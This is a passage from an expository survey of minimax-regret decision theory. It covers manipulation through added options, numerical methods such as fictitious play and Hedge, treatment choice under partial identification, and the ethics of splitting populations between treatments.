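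Anderson and Zachary are more worried about manipulation. They prove that, for a planner who picks single options, adding a suitably designed option can make the rule select any existing option that is strictly best in at least one state. In their example with three projects, X, Y and Z, whose costs are additive, the planner should build Y alone if Z is on the list, but both X and Y if it is not. The firm behind X therefore benefits if nobody proposes Z, even though the planner would not build Z in either case. This could matter in practice, because Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret in its yearly review of which network reinforcements to start. Measuring each option against the median option instead of the best one would make such manipulation harder.

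Anderson and Zachary consider rules that score options by a continuous function of their regrets that never falls as a regret rises. They show that, with three or more options, any such rule that satisfies IIA amounts to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. A chooser who has no probabilities must therefore either accept that the choice depends on which other options are on the menu or give up on regret rules of this kind.

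Defenders of the rule accept that it violates IIA. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, proposes that these violations are how people's behaviour reflects ambiguity. The A/B table makes this reading plausible. For someone with a single prior, adding C would raise the expected regret of A and B by the same amount, 2 times the probability of state 2, and so would not affect the choice between them. Someone whose choice does change when C is added cannot be working from a single prior.

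Stoye also replaces IIA with weaker conditions that the rule does satisfy. Under one of them, a new option that is no better in any state than the best existing option in that state must not change the choice, unless the chooser takes the new option. C would have been such an option if its payoff in state 2 had been 6, and the mix would have stayed at 0.375. Another condition applies IIA in full when there is no uncertainty about what each option yields.

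Manski's defence is more practical. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) he cites the economist Amartya Sen's argument that obeying an axiom such as IIA is not in itself a sound test of a decision rule. Manski adds that a rule should be judged by its effect on welfare, and that breaking IIA never leads minimax regret to a dominated choice. In the example, the old mix has expected payoffs of 6.25 and 2.25 in the two states and the new one has 5 and 3, so neither is better in both.

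These replies answer the charge of irrationality well. They are weaker against manipulation, since a rival who can move the planner from one undominated choice to another may still benefit. The best protection is probably to fix the list of options before anyone calculates regrets, and to check that the chooser could actually adopt each option that is best in some state. C belongs in the table only if the chooser could adopt it, because only then has a chooser in state 2 passed up a payoff of 8.

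### Approximate solutions

The linear program needs a list of options and a list of states, and sometimes one of the lists is too long to write down. There may be billions of routes through a road network, for example. For many such problems, finding the best *single* option under minimax regret is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. But Mastin and colleagues show that if there is a fast way to find the best option when costs are known, there is also a fast way to find the best mix.

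With a few options and many states, the simplest approach is a grid search, which tries every combination of weights in steps of, say, 0.01, works out the maximum regret of each, and keeps the combination with the lowest. In the A/B table this gives a weight of 0.37 on B and a maximum regret of 3.78, close to the true 3.75. Three options require 5,151 combinations and four require 176,851, but six require nearly 97 million. Because the maximum regret is a convex function of the weights, any local minimum is also a global minimum, so a search that keeps moving toward lower maximum regret will reach it without trying every combination.

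Neither approach is practical for the treatment rules that econometricians study. A treatment rule specifies which treatment to give after each possible set of trial results, and the number of possible rules is enormous. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (Guggenberger and Huang, 2025) instead uses *fictitious play*. The mathematician Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this method works. The two sides of the game take turns. On each turn, a player finds the best reply to the other side's past choices, treating them as a mix, and adds that reply to its own record.

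In the A/B table, suppose the chooser starts with A. The opponent picks state 2, the worst state for A. The best reply to state 2 is B, so the chooser's record is now half A and half B. The worst state for that mix is state 1, so the opponent's record becomes half state 1 and half state 2. The best reply to that record is A, which makes the chooser's mix two thirds A and one third B, with a maximum regret of 4. The opponent answers with state 2, and its record of one third state 1 and two thirds state 2 guarantees a regret of at least 3.33. After three rounds, therefore, the minimax regret must lie between 3.33 and 4. The maximum regret can rise between rounds (it goes back up to 5 in the next one), so Guggenberger and Huang advise keeping the best mix found so far.

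The main application is a choice between two treatments that either succeed or fail, after a trial of each. Two features make the calculation manageable. The chooser can find the best reply by using Bayes' rule to work out which treatment has the higher expected success rate after each possible trial result, instead of searching through all the rules. The opponent picks from a grid of about a million pairs of success rates. Searching this grid takes most of the computing time, and the time it needs grows exponentially with the number of treatments. A coarse grid also leaves out some bad states, so it can make the maximum regret look lower than it is.

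With 300 patients on each treatment, there are about 10 to the power 13,637 rules to mix, even after Guggenberger and Huang use symmetry to shorten the list. The known minimax regret for this case is 0.006940. After 2,000 rounds, which took 51 minutes on a desktop computer, their program reached 0.006939, which is slightly too low because of the grid. The starting point hardly mattered. With 60 patients on each treatment, they ran the program once from a sensible rule and once from a terrible one whose maximum regret was 0.385. After 150 rounds, both runs were within 0.0001 of the true value, 0.0155. The weight given to each new reply mattered more. The program converged much faster when recent rounds counted for more than when every round counted equally, as in Robinson's version.

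The method is most useful where no formula exists. For trials with unequal numbers of patients, the rules that Guggenberger and Huang found had a maximum regret at most 0.00009 above the lowest possible on their grid. They also solved cases with two new treatments and a known status quo. In another set of problems, the planner knew that one treatment's success rate was between 0.9 and 1.2 times the other's. With five patients on each treatment, choosing the treatment with more successes had a maximum regret of 0.059, compared with 0.036 for the rule they computed.

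Fictitious play has no useful guarantee on how long it will take, and in some games it is very slow. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues offer an algorithm that has such a guarantee, known in computer science as *Hedge*. It starts with equal weights on all options. In each round it finds the worst state for the current weights, then shrinks each option's weight according to its regret in that state, with larger cuts for larger regrets. The final answer is the average of the weights over all rounds, and the list of worst states approximates the least favourable prior. If there are I options, no regret exceeds M, and the chooser will accept a maximum regret within ε of the lowest possible, then 2M² ln(I)/ε² rounds are always enough.

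With M = 10 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 14,000 rounds for two options and 138,000 for a thousand, so the number of rounds grows slowly as options are added. Halving ε, however, quadruples the number of rounds. Guggenberger and Huang calculate that, under the formula, a version of Hedge adapted to their problem would need 3.4 billion rounds to guarantee the accuracy that fictitious play reached in 2,000. The comparison is a little unfair to Hedge, since the formula covers the worst case and the user can stop early. In both methods, the gap between the best ceiling and the best floor shows how much a better mix could still reduce maximum regret, and the user can stop once that amount is too small to matter.

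## Setting the mix from data

Guggenberger and Huang computed treatment rules that start from a sample instead of known bounds and assign a weight to every possible dataset. The same state can produce lucky and unlucky samples, so the chooser follows Wald and averages a rule's regret in each state over all the datasets that state could produce.

For a rule that always picks one option outright, the average loss, or regret, is the chance of picking the worse option times the loss from doing so. *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions* (Manski 2019) gives the example of a cancer whose existing treatment yields a mean survival of one year. A new treatment yields either a third of a year or five years. Suppose doctors adopt it only if it passes a conventional hypothesis test, with a 5% chance of adopting it when it is worse and a 20% chance of rejecting it when it is better. The regret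 is 0.05 × 2/3, or about 0.03 years, if the new treatment is worse, and 0.2 × 4, or 0.8 years, if it is better. Swapping the two error rates would cut the maximum regret to 0.2 years.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a health service is considering replacing its current treatment. A trial on volunteers in another country found that a new treatment raised the recovery rate by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 1 point. The standard error measures *sampling error*, which is how much the estimate would vary from one sample of volunteers to another. A larger trial would give a more precise estimate.

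But the health service's own patients may respond differently from the trial's volunteers. If the effect among its patients could be up to 2 points higher or lower than the effect in the trial, even an infinitely large trial would only narrow it to a range 4 points wide, so it is only partially identified.

Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, describe such problems with two numbers: σ, the standard error, and k, the largest possible gap between the effect in the trial and the effect in the population to be treated. Here σ is 1 and k is 2. They assume the estimate is normally distributed around the trial effect.

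If k is zero, a large enough trial would show which treatment is better. The minimax-regret rule then gives everyone the new treatment if the estimate is positive and nobody if it is negative. Stoye proved a similar result in 2009 for treatments that either succeed or fail. After a trial with equal numbers on each treatment, the planner should adopt the one with more successes and flip a coin only if there is a tie. Manski reports that with 145 patients on each treatment, this rule has a maximum regret of 0.01, compared with 0.05 for a conventional test.

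Deliberate mixing is unnecessary in these cases because sampling error already hedges the decision. If the true effect is close to zero, about half of all possible samples favour each treatment. If it is large, a mistake would cause a large loss but is unlikely.

### Where randomizing starts

The sign rule also stays optimal for small positive k. Qiu and Stoye put the limit at k = σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ. Below that limit, the planner can ignore the identification problem.

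To see where the limit comes from, suppose the trial effect is exactly zero and the effect at home is either k or −k. The trial data look the same in both cases, so any rule has the same average weight on the new treatment in both, and in one of them its regret is at least k/2. No rule can therefore have a maximum regret below k/2. Now let the trial effect be μ and the effect at home μ + k. The sign rule's regret is

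(μ + k) × Φ(−μ/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This equals k/2 at μ = 0. As μ falls below zero, there is less to lose, but the trial is more likely to mislead. Differentiating at μ = 0 shows that the second effect is stronger whenever k is above 1.25σ, which pushes the regret above k/2. In the health service's case it peaks at 1.05 points, when the trial effect is about −0.33 and the effect at home about 1.67. The best achievable figure is 1 point.

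To achieve it, the service has to respond less sharply to the estimate. Stoye found in 2012 that the service could do this by adding random noise to the estimate and choosing a treatment by the sign of the result. If the noise is normal with standard deviation s, the right s satisfies σ² + s² = 2k²/π, which makes k 1.25 times the combined standard deviation of the estimate and the noise. Here s is 1.24, so an estimate of 1 point puts a weight of Φ(1/1.24), or 79%, on the new treatment.

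### Many optimal rules, and the one that randomizes least

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that Stoye's rule is one of infinitely many with the same maximum regret. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- The estimates are normally distributed with known variances.
- The set of possible states is convex and symmetric, so reversing every effect in a possible state gives another possible state.
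- The payoff difference between the options and the means of the estimates are both linear in the state.
- Some optimal rule relies on a single weighted average of the estimates, has an average weight of one half when all the trial effects are zero, and has its maximum regret there.
- The bounds are wide enough relative to sampling error, which in the health service's problem means k above 1.25σ.

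All the optimal rules randomize for some datasets if they depend on the same weighted average and never put less weight on the new treatment as that average rises. Without these restrictions, a planner could avoid explicit randomization by using an irrelevant detail of the data, such as the last digit of an estimate, as a random number.

Other criteria do little to narrow the choice. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that under partial identification no rule is dominated, not even one that adopts a treatment when its trial results are terrible. Maximin typically leads to a choice that doesn't depend on the data, as in Savage's ladder example.

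Since policymakers may be reluctant to treat similar people differently, Montiel Olea and colleagues single out the optimal rule that randomizes over the narrowest range of estimates. For an estimate y between −ρ and ρ,

weight on the new treatment = (y + ρ)/(2ρ).

If the estimate is above ρ, everyone gets the new treatment, and if it is below −ρ, nobody does. The cutoff ρ is the positive solution of ρ = k(2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1) and is always smaller than k. In the health service's case ρ is 1.88, so with an estimate of 1 the share who get the new treatment is (1 + 1.88)/(2 × 1.88), or 77%.

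This is the population-level formula with ρ in place of k. A planner who knew that the trial effect was exactly 1 would put the effect at home between −1 and 3 and give the new treatment to 75% of patients. Using the population-level formula as if the estimate were exact raises maximum regret here by less than 0.001 points. A planner can safely use k instead of ρ when k is at least twice σ.

Montiel Olea and colleagues illustrate the rules with a policymaker who has estimates from two other countries, using figures based on earlier work by the economists Ishihara and Kitagawa. On a scale of background characteristics, the two countries are 7.5 and 7.9 units from the policymaker's own, in opposite directions. The policy's effect can change by at most 2.5 per unit, so k is 18.75 for the nearer country, whose estimate has a standard error of 3.9. This is far above 4.9, the value of k at which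 randomizing starts. If the nearer country's estimate is 10, the least-randomizing rule gives the policy to 77% of people and the noise rule to 76%. If it is 19, the least-randomizing rule gives the policy to everyone and the noise rule to 91%. Both rules have a maximum regret of 9.4, compared with 12.5 for following the sign of the nearer country's estimate.

Both rules ignore the second country, although it is almost as close and its estimate is more precise, with a standard error of 2.4. This seems wasteful. A rule can be optimal in the worst case and use the data poorly in other cases. Still, the least-randomizing rule has a lower worst regret than the noise rule for nearly every true effect in the nearer country.

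The cutoff can also show how far the effects at home and in the trial could differ before a positive estimate no longer justified treating everyone. Setting ρ equal to the estimate and solving for k gives this limit, k = y/(2Φ(y/σ) − 1), which is 1.46 points for the health service. With a difference of up to 1.46 points, the service could still give everyone the new treatment, even though an effect of −0.46 at home would then be consistent with the estimate. Montiel Olea and colleagues propose the same check for studies without random assignment, where k measures the possible bias from unobserved differences between people.

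Qiu and Stoye apply the rule to education subsidies in Colombia, which went to students who met cutoffs for ability and family wealth. The government later raised the ability cutoff. The data identify the subsidy's effect on college attendance only for students right at the old cutoffs, but the change would also affect students further above the old ability cutoff, so they assume a limit on how quickly the effect can change with ability. They estimate that raising the cutoff would cause a net loss of about $6,300 per affected student, with a standard error of about $1,100. The weights on raising the cutoff are below.

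| Largest change in the subsidy's effect per point of ability | Raise by 8 points | Raise by 32 points | Raise by 38 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 percentage point | 0 | 6% | 11% |
| 1.5 percentage points | 0 | 21% | 24% |

The weight is positive only where k is larger than the estimated loss and raising the cutoff might therefore still help. Even the 0.5-point limit is looser than Qiu and Stoye's rough guess from the data, so the case against raising the cutoff is fairly strong. That case rests, however, on what they call leaps of faith, such as treating the distribution of students as known.

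### Missing outcomes

Partial identification also arises when some outcomes are missing. In an observational study, nobody reveals how they would have done on the treatment they did not take. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Let p(A) be the fraction of the study population whose outcome under A is observed and e(A) the average of those outcomes, with p(B) and e(B) defined likewise. If p(A) + p(B) is at most 1, Manski's rule is

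weight on B = (e(B)p(B) + 1 − p(B) − e(A)p(A))/(2 − p(A) − p(B)).

The numerator is the most by which B could beat A, and the denominator adds the most by which A could beat B. Suppose 60% of people took A and half of them recovered, while the other 40% took B and 70% of them recovered. The weight on B is then 0.28 + 0.6 − 0.30, or 58%. This is the share of people who took B and recovered (28%) plus the share who took A and did not recover (30%), and the weight takes this form whenever the study records everyone's actual outcome.

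A planner who has only a sample uses sample figures in place of the population ones. Manski proved that this is a minimax-regret rule at any sample size when the total p(A) + p(B) is known. The sample weight equals the population weight on average, and expected regret depends only on that average.

A larger sample does not reduce the maximum expected regret. The health service could pick one person from the study at random and give everyone B if that person had recovered on B or failed to recover on A, and otherwise give everyone A. It would choose B with probability 58%, so its maximum expected regret in this population would be 0.24, the same as if it had the whole population's records and split the patients between the two treatments. But if it chose A, the actual loss could be 0.58.

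When p(A) + p(B) exceeds 1, as in a trial with few dropouts, one treatment may be better whatever the missing outcomes are. In that case, Manski can justify the sample version only for large samples.

### Squaring the regret

Few people would set health policy from one patient's record, but the one-person rule looks acceptable only because, under ordinary regret, a 42% chance of losing 0.58 is no worse than a certain loss of 0.24. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2022) proposes squaring the regret before averaging it over datasets. The mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so *mean square regret* penalizes a rule whose losses vary widely from sample to sample. When B leads by 0.58, the one-person rule has a mean square regret of 0.42 × 0.58², or 0.14, while the split has 0.24², or 0.06.

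Under this criterion the best rule gives some weight to both treatments for every dataset, even when k is zero. The weight on the new treatment is

exp(2at)/(exp(2at) + 1),

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error (the usual t-statistic) and a is about 1.23 when k is zero. With t = 1, exp(2.46) is 11.7, and the weight is 11.7/12.7, or 92%. Ordinary minimax regret would give everyone the new treatment. At t = 2 the weight is 99%, so the two criteria differ mainly when the evidence is weak.

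The formula comes from the least favourable prior, under which the true effect is equally likely to be 1.23 standard errors above or below zero. The weight is the probability that the new treatment is better, given that prior and the data. Kitagawa and colleagues suggest reading the weight as the strength of the evidence. That is a reasonable summary, but a planner with a realistic prior would not put the probability at 92%.

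*Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2023) extends the rule to positive values of k. The formula stays the same, but a gets smaller as k/σ grows. The value of a is the one between 0 and 1.23 that maximizes (a + k/σ)²R(a), where R(a) is the mean square of the weight on the wrong treatment when the size of the trial effect, measured in standard errors, is a. For the health service, with k/σ = 2, a is about 0.47 and the weight at t = 1 is 72%. As k grows without limit, a falls to zero and the rule splits patients evenly whatever the trial found.

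### Planning before the data and deciding afterwards

A planner may have usable probabilities for some unknowns but not others. In *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024) study a planner who thinks the trial effect is equally likely to be m or −m but has no probabilities for how far the effect at home differs from it. The planner therefore has a set of priors, and *robust Bayes* methods guard against the worst prior in the set.

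Before seeing the data, the planner can choose a complete rule that minimizes the largest expected regret under any of the priors. Or the planner can wait for the data, update every prior, and choose the weight that minimizes the largest expected regret under the updated priors. With a single prior, the two methods always agree. With this set of priors and with mixing allowed, they agree only if m is at least k, so that the sign of the trial effect determines the sign of the effect at home.

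Suppose m = 1 in the health service's problem. If the weight on the new treatment is chosen after seeing the data, the best weight is 75% if the estimate is positive and 25% if it is negative. If the rule is chosen before seeing the data, its weight must average 75% over all the samples that could arise when the trial effect is 1. In 16% of those samples the estimate is negative and the weight is low. A rule that depends only on the estimate's sign therefore needs a weight of 87% after a positive estimate and 13% after a negative one.

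By its own standard, each method finds the other's weights too costly. Before the data, the largest expected regret is 0.75 points for the 87/13 rule and 0.99 for the 75/25 rule. After an estimate of 1 point, it is 0.93 for a weight of 75% and 1.07 for a weight of 87%. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues explain the disagreement as a difference in the order of moves. In the before-data game, Nature has to pick a prior without knowing the sample, and in the after-data game it picks one after seeing the sample. (A planner may feel a similar pull to reconsider after drawing a lottery.)

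Forbidding mixes does not always remove the disagreement. If the health service decided after seeing the data, it would adopt the treatment whenever the estimate was positive. If it chose a rule before seeing the data, it would do better to adopt the treatment only if the estimate exceeded 0.33 points or, equally well, only if it exceeded −0.33. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues do not favour either method, and they expect similar conflicts with richer sets of priors.

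### Choosing a criterion

How much the choice of criterion matters depends on k. The following shares of patients receive the new treatment when the estimate is 1 point with a standard error of 1.

| k | Least-randomizing rule | Noise rule | Mean square regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| 2 | 77% | 79% | 72% |
| 4 | 63% | 63% | 62% |

For k of 0 or 1, the sign rule replaces the first two. If k is several times the standard error, the criteria nearly agree, and a practitioner should focus on finding a defensible k. Raising k from 2 to 4 changes the weight more than any change of criterion.

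With a smaller k, the practitioner has to decide whether bad luck in the sample matters in its own right. An agency that makes hundreds of similar decisions can expect lucky and unlucky samples to balance out, so it can use ordinary regret and, once k exceeds 1.25σ, the least-randomizing rule. Mean square regret makes more sense for a single large decision, if the planner can split the population between treatments. If one random draw decided everyone's treatment, it would bring back the variance that the squared criterion is meant to reduce.

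The choice of criterion also depends on whether the data are already in. In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, Opocher (2026) stresses that a guarantee averaged over datasets describes the procedure, not the quality of the recommendation from one particular sample. Such a guarantee suits a regulator who must publish a protocol before any trial begins. A planner who made no commitment and already has the results has more reason to use the after-data criterion, but only with a prior for the trial effect that others would accept. For a planner without such a prior, Opocher suggests recomputing the worst case over the states that remain possible given the data.

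The planner should always choose the criterion and k before seeing the estimate. With k at 1, the same result supports treating anywhere from 82% to 100% of patients, depending on the criterion, so a planner who chose afterward could pick whichever criterion gave a convenient answer.

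## Carrying out the mix by splitting a population, drawing lots or varying over time

A health service that has settled on a weight of 0.375 for treatment B can give B to three patients in every eight, make a separate draw for each patient, or make one draw and give everybody the same treatment. The expected regret in the A/B table is 3.75 in all three cases, but the possible outcomes for patients are very different. A service that treats people in successive groups can also change the weights as it learns.

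### What a community can do and a patient cannot

The difference is clearest in Manski's x-pox epidemic, where only one of the two treatments works. A public health agency that gives each treatment to half the community is certain to save half. If the agency instead tosses one coin to choose a single treatment for everyone, each person's chance of survival and the expected share of survivors are still one half, but either everyone survives or everyone dies.

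Manski points out that no individual can hedge in this way. Each person takes one treatment and lives or dies, so only the community can diversify. A doctor with one patient cannot diversify either, because even if the doctor tosses a coin to choose, the patient gets only one treatment.

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) sets out a simple comparison that gives the minimax-regret choice for a doctor who has to pick a single treatment. Suppose treatment A gives a welfare of 1 to a healthy patient and 0 to an ill one, while treatment B gives 0.8 either way. B is then better if the chance of illness is above 0.2. A doctor who knows only that this chance lies between 0.1 and 0.4 compares the midpoint, 0.25, with the threshold and chooses B, with a maximum regret of 0.1. A planner with a whole population of such patients would give B to two thirds of them, a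 share that the doctor in effect has to round to zero or one, and would bring the maximum regret down to 0.067.

But most doctors see many patients and can split them. Manski (2023), in *Social Planning under Uncertainty*, describes work with Rachel Cassidy on tuberculosis. A clinician has to decide whether to order a test, and whether to prescribe antibiotics in each of three cases: without a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The clinician may not know how common the disease is among such patients, or how far to trust a test result. Cassidy and Manski apply minimax regret to each of the four decisions separately, because applying it to the whole sequence looked too complex. Wherever the better action is unclear, the clinician divides the patients, so some people with a negative result might get antibiotics and others not. This piecemeal method may not minimize maximum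 regret for the whole sequence, but it is realistic where different clinicians make the different decisions.

A population is unlikely to split between treatments by itself. In the first version of the x-pox example, from Manski's *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* (2005), everyone agrees that one treatment has a 70% chance of being the right one and the other has a 30% chance. If people chose for themselves, they would all take the first, and there would be a 30% chance that nobody survived. Somebody therefore has to organise the split, and some people will get a treatment they would not have picked.

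### Separate draws and one shared draw

A clinician whose patients arrive one at a time may find it easier to draw lots for each patient than to set quotas in advance. In state 1 of the A/B table, each draw picks B with probability 0.375, and the regret is 10 if it does and 0 otherwise. The regret per case therefore averages 3.75, with a standard deviation of 10 × √(0.375 × 0.625), or 4.84. If the draws are independent, the average regret over n cases has a standard deviation of 4.84/√n. In state 2, the regret comes from drawing A and is only 6, so the standard deviation is smaller.

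| Number of cases | Separate draws, state 1 | Separate draws, state 2 | One shared draw, state 1 | One shared draw, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.84 | 2.90 | 4.84 | 2.90 |
| 10 | 1.53 | 0.92 | 4.84 | 2.90 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 4.84 | 2.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 4.84 | 2.90 |

The figures are standard deviations of the average regret per case. With 100 separate draws in state 1, the average regret will be between about 2.8 and 4.7 roughly 95% of the time, whereas with one shared draw it is either 0 or 10, however many patients there are.

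Because expected regret is 3.75 in both states, average regret over many cases will be close to 3.75 even if the state changes from one case to the next. A person who has nothing to divide but faces the same table repeatedly can therefore carry out the mix by varying the choice over time. Each draw has to be independent of the state and of the other draws. A person who drew once and followed the result on every occasion would lose the benefit.

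Fixed quotas do better still, because if exactly 375 of 1,000 patients get B, the average regret is 3.75 with no spread. A small group may not divide in that proportion. With four patients, the service can give B to one, for a maximum average regret of 4.5, or to two, for a maximum of 5. Tossing a fair coin to choose between these quotas brings the expected regret back to 3.75 in both states, and the average regret can then be no higher than 5, instead of 10.

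The payoffs in the table are averages, and patients respond differently to the same treatment. The service should therefore pick at random which patients get B, but in a small group it may happen to pick those whom B suits least. Manski assumes a population so large that such differences average out, which is reasonable for a national health service but not for a ward of twenty patients.

Manski notes that a split is not a lottery even when the patients are picked at random, because the share given each treatment stays fixed. Ordinary expected regret is the same for both, but the squared regret of Kitagawa and colleagues differs. If regret in the x-pox example is the share of the community that dies, an even split has a squared regret of 0.25 for certain, while one coin toss for everybody has a squared regret of 0 or 1, which averages 0.5.

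### When welfare is not linear

The calculations so far treat welfare as proportional to the average payoff, so saving 100 people is twice as good as saving 50. Manski also considers planners for whom welfare is some other increasing function of the average. In x-pox he would probably choose one that falls without limit as the survival rate approaches zero. He mentions the logarithm and functions that curve more sharply, but he is not sure which he would use.

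Suppose a known option is worth 2 and an uncertain one is worth either 1 or 4. With linear welfare, the formula for an innovation gives the uncertain option a share of (4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or two thirds. Now let welfare be the natural logarithm of the average payoff, and let z be the share on the uncertain option. The average is 2 − z if that option is worth 1, and 2 + 2z if it is worth 4. The regrets are

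ln 2 − ln(2 − z) and ln 4 − ln(2 + 2z).

They are equal when 2/(2 − z) = 4/(2 + 2z), which gives z = 1/2. The average payoff is then 1.5 in one case and 3 in the other, and the regret is ln(4/3), or about 0.288, in both.

A lottery over the whole population never produces these in-between averages, because everyone gets the same option and welfare is ln 1, ln 2 or ln 4. If the chance of drawing the uncertain option is q, expected regret is q ln 2 when that option is worth 1 and (1 − q) ln 2 when it is worth 4. The best q is also one half, but the maximum expected regret is 0.347.

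| Choice, with log welfare | Regret if the uncertain option is worth 1 | Regret if it is worth 4 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known option only | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Split with two thirds on the uncertain option | 0.405 | 0.182 | 0.405 |
| Lottery with even chances | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| Split with half on the uncertain option | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.288 |

The even split beats the even lottery because the logarithm is *concave*, meaning that each extra unit adds less than the one before. The logarithm of an average is therefore higher than the average of the logarithms. For any concave welfare function, a split beats a lottery with the same weights, whatever the weights are. In the second row, however, a planner who cares about the logarithm but computes the share with the linear formula does worse than the lottery.

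In the x-pox example with log welfare, splitting the community evenly between the two treatments has a regret of ln 2, or about 0.693. Tossing a coin to choose one treatment for the whole community has infinite expected regret, because it might leave no survivors.

Welfare can also be convex in the average payoff, in which case a lottery does better than a split. If welfare is the square of the average payoff, the best split in the same example has a maximum regret of 2.63 and the best lottery 2.4. Such cases arise when partial success is worth little. Suppose ten sailors on a remote island catch x-pox and need at least eight people to sail home. Giving each treatment to half of them would save five, who would be stranded, while tossing a coin to choose one treatment for everyone would give all ten an even chance of getting home.

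The curvature of the welfare function changes the best split between two options. But Manski proves that when either option might be better, the share assigned to each is strictly between 0 and 1 for any continuous increasing welfare function. The argument is the same as for linear welfare, except that the two lines that cross are now curves.

Concave welfare can also give a planner who has probabilities a reason to split the population. In the first x-pox example, where the probabilities are 70% and 30%, a planner with linear welfare gives everyone the treatment more likely to work. A planner with log welfare maximizes 0.7 ln z + 0.3 ln(1 − z), where z is the share given that treatment, and so chooses z = 0.7. A planner may therefore split the population out of aversion to disaster, even when sure of the probabilities.

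### Revising the split as results come in

Suppose x-pox arrives in two waves. If the agency divides the first wave evenly between the two treatments, half of those people survive, and the agency then knows how to save everyone in the second. Manski thinks this strengthens the case for splitting. The example is not ideal, because giving everyone in the first wave the same treatment would be just as informative. If they all died, the agency would know that the other treatment works.

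The school district from the earlier section illustrates this better, because a district that enrolled nobody in the summer programme would learn nothing about it. Under the *adaptive minimax-regret* criterion, the district recalculates the share to enrol from each new year group, using what it knows at the time. It starts with a status quo average of 2.7 grades and a range of 0 to 4 for the programme, which give a share of 0.325.

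A year later, the district sees that 90% of the pupils who attended the programme have completed their first grade of high school. The programme's average must therefore be at least 0.9, and it can be at most 3.9 because three years are left. The new share is (3.9 − 2.7)/(3.9 − 0.9), or 0.4. In the second year 80% complete a grade, which moves the range to between 1.7 and 3.7. The rate is 70% in each of the last two years.

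| Year group | Possible average under the programme | Share in the programme | Maximum regret | Actual average for the year group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to 4 | 0.325 | 0.88 | 2.83 |
| Second | 0.9 to 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 2.86 |
| Third | 1.7 to 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.90 |
| Fourth | 2.4 to 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 2.98 |
| Fifth | 3.1 | 1 | 0 | 3.10 |

If the programme had failed, with only half of the first group completing a grade each year, the share would have fallen to 0.27 after one year and 0.15 after two. The possible average would have ranged from 0.5 to 3.5 after one year and from 1 to 3 after two. After three years the highest possible average would have been 2.5, below the status quo, so the district would have closed the programme.

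Under the criterion, each year group gets the split that would be right for it if there were no later groups, and the learning is a by-product. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, adds that the criterion maximizes learning over time. That is a weak claim when year groups are large, since a randomly chosen 2% of pupils would reveal the programme's average almost as well as 32.5%. The worst-case regret of the pupils now in school justifies the larger share. The method also relies on each new group responding as earlier groups did, and a district that has reached a share of 1 no longer has a comparison group to check this.

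Each of these splits has the form of a randomized experiment, but Manski lists several differences from ordinary trials. Trials for drug approval in the United States typically give the new drug to two or three thousand people, out of a patient population that may number in the millions. They recruit volunteers, whereas an adaptive split draws from everyone the policy is meant for. Trials are often too short to measure the health outcomes that matter, so researchers may record cholesterol instead of heart attacks. A trial also usually ends in a hypothesis test, after which either everyone or no one gets the new treatment.

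An adaptive split needs an organization that can set treatment for a large group and follow the results. Manski suggests the Military Health System in the United States and the National Health Service in Britain. In 2005 he proposed a version for drug regulators, who would cap the sales of a new drug and raise the cap as evidence of its benefit accumulated.

A government can also vary policy by place. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2020) argued against calls for a single pandemic policy across the American states. Some states could suppress the virus while others slowed it, which would guard against a gross error everywhere and yield evidence about both policies. He conceded that the actual variation was not random, because each state chose for its own reasons. A state that reopened early may have differed from its neighbours in many other ways, so comparing their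 results is much less informative than comparing the pupils in the school example. The federal government could use incentives to encourage a more useful pattern, as it did for welfare programmes in the late 1980s.

### Whether equals may receive different treatment

No one objects when investors diversify, but Manski has found that people object when he proposes the same for medical treatment. They argue that a just government treats equals equally. A split gives different treatments to people who look the same to the planner.

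His reply distinguishes two senses of equal treatment. A split treats everyone alike before the draw (*ex ante*), since each person has the same chance of each treatment, but not after it (*ex post*). In x-pox, giving everybody treatment A is equal in both senses and also equalizes the outcomes, since all live or all die. An even split gives everyone the same chance but saves only half.

Democracies mostly insist on equality after the fact. Two Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same federal tax, and people would not accept a lottery over tax rates. The exceptions Manski lists are the Vietnam draft lottery, the Green Card lottery, jury service, random tax audits, drug tests and airport searches. He admits that governments did not adopt them to cope with ambiguity. The closest precedent is the clinical trial, which medical ethics allows only when nobody can say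 which treatment is better. The minimax-regret rule recommends a split in the same situation.

One can argue on philosophical grounds that equal chances are worth something in themselves. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, discuss an example by the economist Peter Diamond in which two people need and deserve a good equally, but only one can have it. Many people would rather toss a coin than hand the good to one of them, even though one person goes without either way. Bradley and Stefánsson explain this by supposing that a 50% chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. On this view, the coin toss benefits both people, including the one who loses.

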